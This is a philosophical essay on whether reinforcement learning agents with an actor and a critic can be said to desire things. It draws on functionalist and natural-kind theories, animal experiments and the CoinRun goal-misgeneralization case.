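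The hand-written policy is contested for a different reason. Millikan and Papineau mainly have biological functions in mind, but a programmer's purpose might give a line of code a function, just as a designer's purpose gives one to a tin opener. But a tin opener has no desire to open tins, so a function of this kind can't be enough for desire. Butlin mentions a robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze. On Butlin's account, the robot isn't an agent, because it didn't learn its movements.

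Butlin also denies that planners are agents, which is harder to accept. Planners are programs that receive a complete model of their environment and use it to work out the best policy. Suppose the programmer replaces the line of code with a model of the wires and a high score for juice. Like the agent that looks ahead before choosing, this program would come close to satisfying the action-based theory with beliefs, although it had never learned anything from reward.

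### What survives without the critic

The frozen policy is the case that matters most in practice, since developers often release a trained policy without its critic. On the reward-based theories, its desire for juice can't be dormant in the way Ben's desire for skates is while he sleeps, because deleting the reward system removes Pober's light bulb, while sleep only turns it off.

The result is less certain with a milder kind of freezing, which sets the step sizes to 0 but keeps the critic. The agent still computes δ when the drink arrives, but nothing changes as a result. For Tan, to constitute something as a reward is to produce a signal that has the potential to cause learning, even if the learning never happens. On that reading, the agent might keep its desire. But it is odd to call δ a learning signal when nothing in the agent can learn from it.

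Suppose that a drug blocks all reward-based learning in Nora for an afternoon and has no other effect. She still looks forward to her tea, puts the kettle on and enjoys the first sip. Hardly anyone would say that she had stopped wanting tea, and it would make little difference if the effect turned out to be permanent. This is evidence that a desire can outlast the machinery for learning. It is not evidence that the frozen policy has a desire, because Nora keeps her beliefs and her pleasure, while the policy keeps only a tendency to press left. (DEDRA, the agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, would be in Nora's position if her demon stopped work.)

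Perhaps the frozen policy's history can supply what it lacks. Butlin uses history in this way to count frozen systems as agents. The alternative is to count anything that can learn to act for the sake of later rewards, which would include untrained systems and exclude frozen ones. Butlin prefers the historical view, partly because a history of learning can set a standard for success. Butlin also accepts the strange consequence that if a perfect replica of a living adult formed by chance in a swamp, it would not immediately be an agent.

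This consequence is worse for desire. Suppose one programmer copies the preferences 1.1 and −1.1 from a trained agent into a new machine, and another programmer happens to choose the same numbers for a second machine. The machines differ only in that the first one's tendency comes from a history of reward, so it is hard to believe that only the first wants juice.

A history of reward can explain what a tendency is for without making it a desire, since habits have that history too. Nora reaches for the old cupboard because reaching there used to get her tea, so one could say that this habit has the function of getting tea. But the habit is distinct from her desire for tea, because that desire leads her to the new cupboard once she notices her mistake.

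### How many features are enough?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holistic theories often leave it somewhat vague what counts as "enough" of the typical features of desire. Its list of these features begins with dispositions to act on one's beliefs about how to get the desired thing, to take pleasure in it, to believe that it is good and to attend to reasons for having it. It then adds some platitudes, for example that creatures tend to desire what they need to survive and that news about what they want captures their attention. The list does not include learning. The full agent, or at least some of its parts, plays two of the three roles, but it has few if any of the listed features.

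Vagueness alone is not a serious objection, since "bald" is vague too and some people are clearly bald. The choice of which platitudes to list matters more, because it can change whether the agent counts as having desires. Lewis's method requires only that the platitudes be common knowledge, so someone could add learning to the list on the ground that everybody knows a treat will teach a dog a trick.

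Lewis takes "enough" to mean that a state of mind has to fit most of the platitudes, so a few of them can be false. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, Y still exists. More generally, the names refer to whatever comes nearest to making the story true, provided it comes near enough. If nothing comes near enough, or if two candidates come equally near, the names refer to nothing.

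In the full agent, the policy plays the motivational role, and whatever makes the drink produce a positive δ plays most of the learning role. This looks like a tie, in which case "desire" refers to neither. A functionalist could break the tie by proposing a compound state of the preference for left, the value of juice and the reward for the drink. Lewis's account doesn't rule this out, and it also allows different states to play the same role in different creatures. The greater difficulty is that his account defines the mental terms together, so either all of them refer or none do. The platitudes about desire often mention belief, and the agent has no beliefs about how to get juice. Even a compound state that played all three roles would therefore satisfy only some of the platitudes.

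A holistic theory like the philosopher Donald Davidson's doesn't need to identify a desire with any one component. On this interpretationist view, a desire is a state of the whole agent, not of the actor or the critic. An agent has a desire if its behaviour justifies interpreting it as having that desire, given general principles such as that agents mostly take suitable means to their ends.

Swapping the wires behind the buttons, so that only the right one brings juice, lets an interpreter distinguish a frozen policy from a fully trained agent that can still learn. The frozen policy keeps pressing left with a probability of 0.90 forever. Suppose the agent that can still learn starts from the same probability, presses left six times without getting any juice, and then happens to press right. The six failures lower the probability of left only to 0.86, because the critic's prediction of juice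 at the light soon falls close to zero. With the prediction that low, the juice from the right button produces a δ of about 0.89 at the usual step sizes, and the probability of left drops to 0.57. One more press on the right takes it below a half.

When the juice moves from one button to the other, the full agent learns over many trials to press the new button. This gives an interpreter a good reason to say that the agent wants juice, which doesn't apply to the frozen policy. On this theory, learning matters because it helps keep an agent's behaviour directed at the same thing when the means of getting it change.

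Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use a similar formal test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent had some goal with how probable it would be if the agent followed some fixed rule. In a small grid world, one policy reliably walked to where the goal had been during training, even after the goal had moved. The test gave it a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, got a probability of 0.07.

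The test requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is hard to write outside small worlds. It is also based only on behaviour, so a hand-written program that walked to the goal would do as well as a trained one. In the task with two buttons, the rule "press left" explains the frozen policy's behaviour at least as well as a desire for juice does, so the case for attributing a desire to the policy is weak.

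### Coupled parts with different objects

A holistic theory should require at least that the parts affect one another and have the same object. It isn't enough for all three roles to be filled, because unrelated things could fill them. If we put the frozen policy in a box with the lone critic from some other task, the box as a whole would act and learn, but nobody would think that putting them together had created a desire.

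The full agent passes the coupling test because δ changes the policy, and the policy's choices determine which situations the critic learns about. In large agents, the actor and critic often share part of a network as well. But the coupling works mainly from one trial to the next, whereas a person's thoughts of tea, her pleasure in them and her steps toward the kettle can influence each other within seconds. It is also vague how quickly the parts must respond to one another, though the speed of their responses can be measured.

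Components that are coupled may not be directed at the same object. Langosco and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was visible.

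The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so a policy that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. But the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The reward was for the coin, the critic's predictions were highest beside the wall, and the policy simply moved right.

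These three objects had coincided throughout training. The agent reached its coin in level after level, and anyone watching would have said that it wanted coins. An agent can therefore succeed, with an actor and a critic that constantly adjust to each other, and still fail the same-object condition, but the failure shows only when the objects are separated. The result also depends on the training, since agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

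The agent with two buttons has a milder version of the problem. Just after someone swaps the wires, its policy favours the left button while its critic still assigns a high value to juice. After enough trials, the policy again favours whichever button leads to juice. So whether the two components have the same object depends on how much time one allows. The same-object condition is still worth adding, because a holistic theory without it doesn't specify what the supposed desire is for.

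### What happens at the wall

The agent at the permeable wall could have a conflict of desires, a habit that overrides a desire, or a mistaken prediction. On the simple action-based theory, the agent wants to move right, and the critic has merely made a bad prediction. On Pober's theory, if we set aside the missing link between cue and object, the agent wants to be at the wall and runs past it out of something like habit. On the original reward-based theory, if the source of reward is part of the agent, the agent wants the coin, and the actor and the critic are both wrong about how to get it.

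An interpreter in Davidson's style would probably accept the action-based theory, since the agent's behaviour reveals only its policy. Lewis's account does not clearly favour any of the three objects. Someone who thinks that "desire" covers several kinds of state need only describe each state and its object. Someone who denies that the agent has desires will see only a mismatch between two components.

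"A conflict of desires" seems the least apt description. A person who gets up to make breakfast while longing for bed feels a pull toward bed, and she might give in to it. The critic's high prediction didn't pull the agent in this way, and the agent never stopped at the wall or turned back. If the agent had still been learning, the prediction would have dropped as it passed the wall without any reward. The resulting negative δ would have weakened its tendency to run on, but only on later attempts.

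The comparison with habit is better. Tan describes Phong, who tends to leave the refrigerator door open when he is very hungry and is annoyed hours later to find that the milk has gone bad. His annoyance shows that he never wanted the door open. The agent shows no comparable reaction at the wall, so there is little reason to say that its habit goes against what it wants.

"A mistaken prediction" accurately describes the critic's error, since its estimate of future reward was much too high when there was no coin by the wall. The policy's error, if it was one, was of a different kind. Its tendency to move right stopped being useful, but it can't be false because it doesn't predict anything.

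### Two minerals or two ingredients

"Jade" is the usual example of a word that seems to name one kind of thing but covers more than one. Some jade is jadeite and some is nephrite, and geologists have to study the two minerals separately. Griffiths argues in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* that "emotion" is also such a word.

Suppose someone pokes a man in the back while he waits outside a nightclub, and he spins round with a threatening face before he has had time to think. This response is automatic, and other primates have closely related ones. By contrast, the guilt someone feels when reflecting on a failing marriage can last through weeks of negotiation and help shape their plans. Griffiths thinks that discoveries about one of these states will often not apply to the other. He defines a natural kind as a category in which findings about a sample reliably extend to the rest, so on his view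 emotion is not a natural kind.

On this view, as *Emotions and Natural Kinds* explains, emotions can still have things in common, but they don't share the sort of properties that scientific psychology investigates. Majeed (2020), in *Is Fear a Natural Kind?*, notes that hardly anyone defends the view that everything we call an emotion belongs to one natural kind. But critics have also attacked Griffiths's claim that basic emotions, such as fear and anger, are natural kinds, so scientists who divide an everyday category in two may have to divide it further.

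By Griffiths's standard, the agent's states seem to need separate names. A finding about the critic need not apply to the policy, as the CoinRun agent shows. There is similar evidence in animals. Tan cites a 1991 experiment in which Berridge and Valenstein made rats eat by electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus. The rats consistently sought out and ate the food, but without the tongue movements and paw licking that normally accompany enjoyment. Berridge describes such animals as wanting something they do not like. Whatever one thinks of this use of "wanting", it would be a mistake to treat wanting and liking as a single state in an experiment.

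However, the comparison with jade has a weakness. A piece of jadeite is a complete piece of jade, and the man's flash of anger is a complete emotion, but it is much less clear that the policy and the critic are each a complete desire. They may be more like two ingredients of one. To show that there are several kinds of desire, we would need several systems that can each do most of what a desire does. The full rats that Dayan describes, which readily took the first step toward food but not the second, are a better example. If Dickinson and Balleine are right about the separate systems behind these steps, a rat may have two kinds of desire for food, and the case for several kinds is stronger in rats than in the agent.

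Even if there are several kinds of desire, people need not give up the word. Pober describes a strict policy under which scientists should stop using a term that turns out to cover two kinds. But Griffiths discusses vitamins, a chemically mixed group with no general theory. "Vitamin" is still a good word for talking about a balanced diet. "Desire" could remain just as useful for explaining what people do, even if it is too coarse for describing a reinforcement learning agent. Butlin takes a similarly relaxed view of agency, assuming from the start that it comes in a range of forms.

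Griffiths also points out that analysing a concept is different from finding a natural kind. "Superlunary" objects are those outside the moon's orbit. The definition is clear, but the objects have too little in common to be a topic for science. So the holistic theory and the view that there are several kinds could both be true. The holistic theory could explain when people use the word "desire", and psychologists could find that several kinds of state fit that explanation.

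### The case for no desires at all

An example from Tan shows why someone might think the concept of desire requires a single state to play all three roles. A baseball player hits a home run. She is exhilarated, goes on practising her swing, and perhaps absorbs how her body moved when she hit the ball. A natural explanation of all this is that she wanted to hit a home run. If her effort, joy and improvement had unrelated explanations, it would be less clear what the desire explained.

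In the agent, the explanations are separate. It presses left because of its preferences, and it has those preferences because earlier presses produced a positive δ. Saying that it wants juice is a convenient summary but doesn't explain anything further.

The everyday concept of desire probably doesn't require this much unity, though. The platitudes are that people usually pursue what they want and enjoy getting it, and these leave open whether the same mechanism is responsible for both. People talked about what they wanted for thousands of years without any view on how many mechanisms were involved.

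Strictly requiring one component to play all three roles could also have absurd results. Berridge's experiments suggest that wanting and liking depend on partly separate systems in mammals, which include humans. If neuroscientists found that the separation was complete, the requirement would imply that nobody had ever desired anything. People would surely drop the requirement before accepting that conclusion.

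A more moderate defender could require only that the roles be closely coordinated, as they are in people but not in the frozen policy. But this is a holistic theory with a strict coupling condition. The agent may still fail to meet that condition, and it may have no desires for other reasons, such as its lack of beliefs about means. In that case, joining the actor and the critic into one component would not be enough to give it desires.

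### Disagreements about the word

Two people could read every line of the agent's code, see every experiment on it, and agree that the preferences select the button and that deleting the critic makes no difference to the next press. If one of them still calls the frozen policy's tendency a desire and the other doesn't, no further experiment on the agent will settle their disagreement. They are like the people in the drawing room, who know what each brother did and are arguing over which of them is X. How many features a holistic theory should require is mostly the same kind of question.

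Other disagreements are about facts. It took observation to find that the CoinRun critic's predictions favoured the wall while the policy moved the agent through it. We also need evidence to tell whether a rat has one motivational system for food or two, and whether the same dopamine signals both teach an animal and move it. There is presumably also a fact about whether anything in a machine feels good, although nobody knows how to establish it.

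How people use the word "desire" is also an empirical question. Lewis calls his account of mental terms a working hypothesis. He had not tested it, but he says it could be tested like any other hypothesis about what words conventionally mean. One could ask people whether Nora still wants tea after the drug has blocked her learning, or whether they would let neuroscientists overrule them about what they want. Their answers would bear on the claim that learning is the hidden essence of desire, since that claim assumes that people use "desire" as they use "water".

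Deciding which component to call a desire would not improve predictions about the agent. One needs to know the preferences to predict the next press. Predicting what the full agent will do after another thousand trials also requires knowing what brings reward and what the critic has learned.
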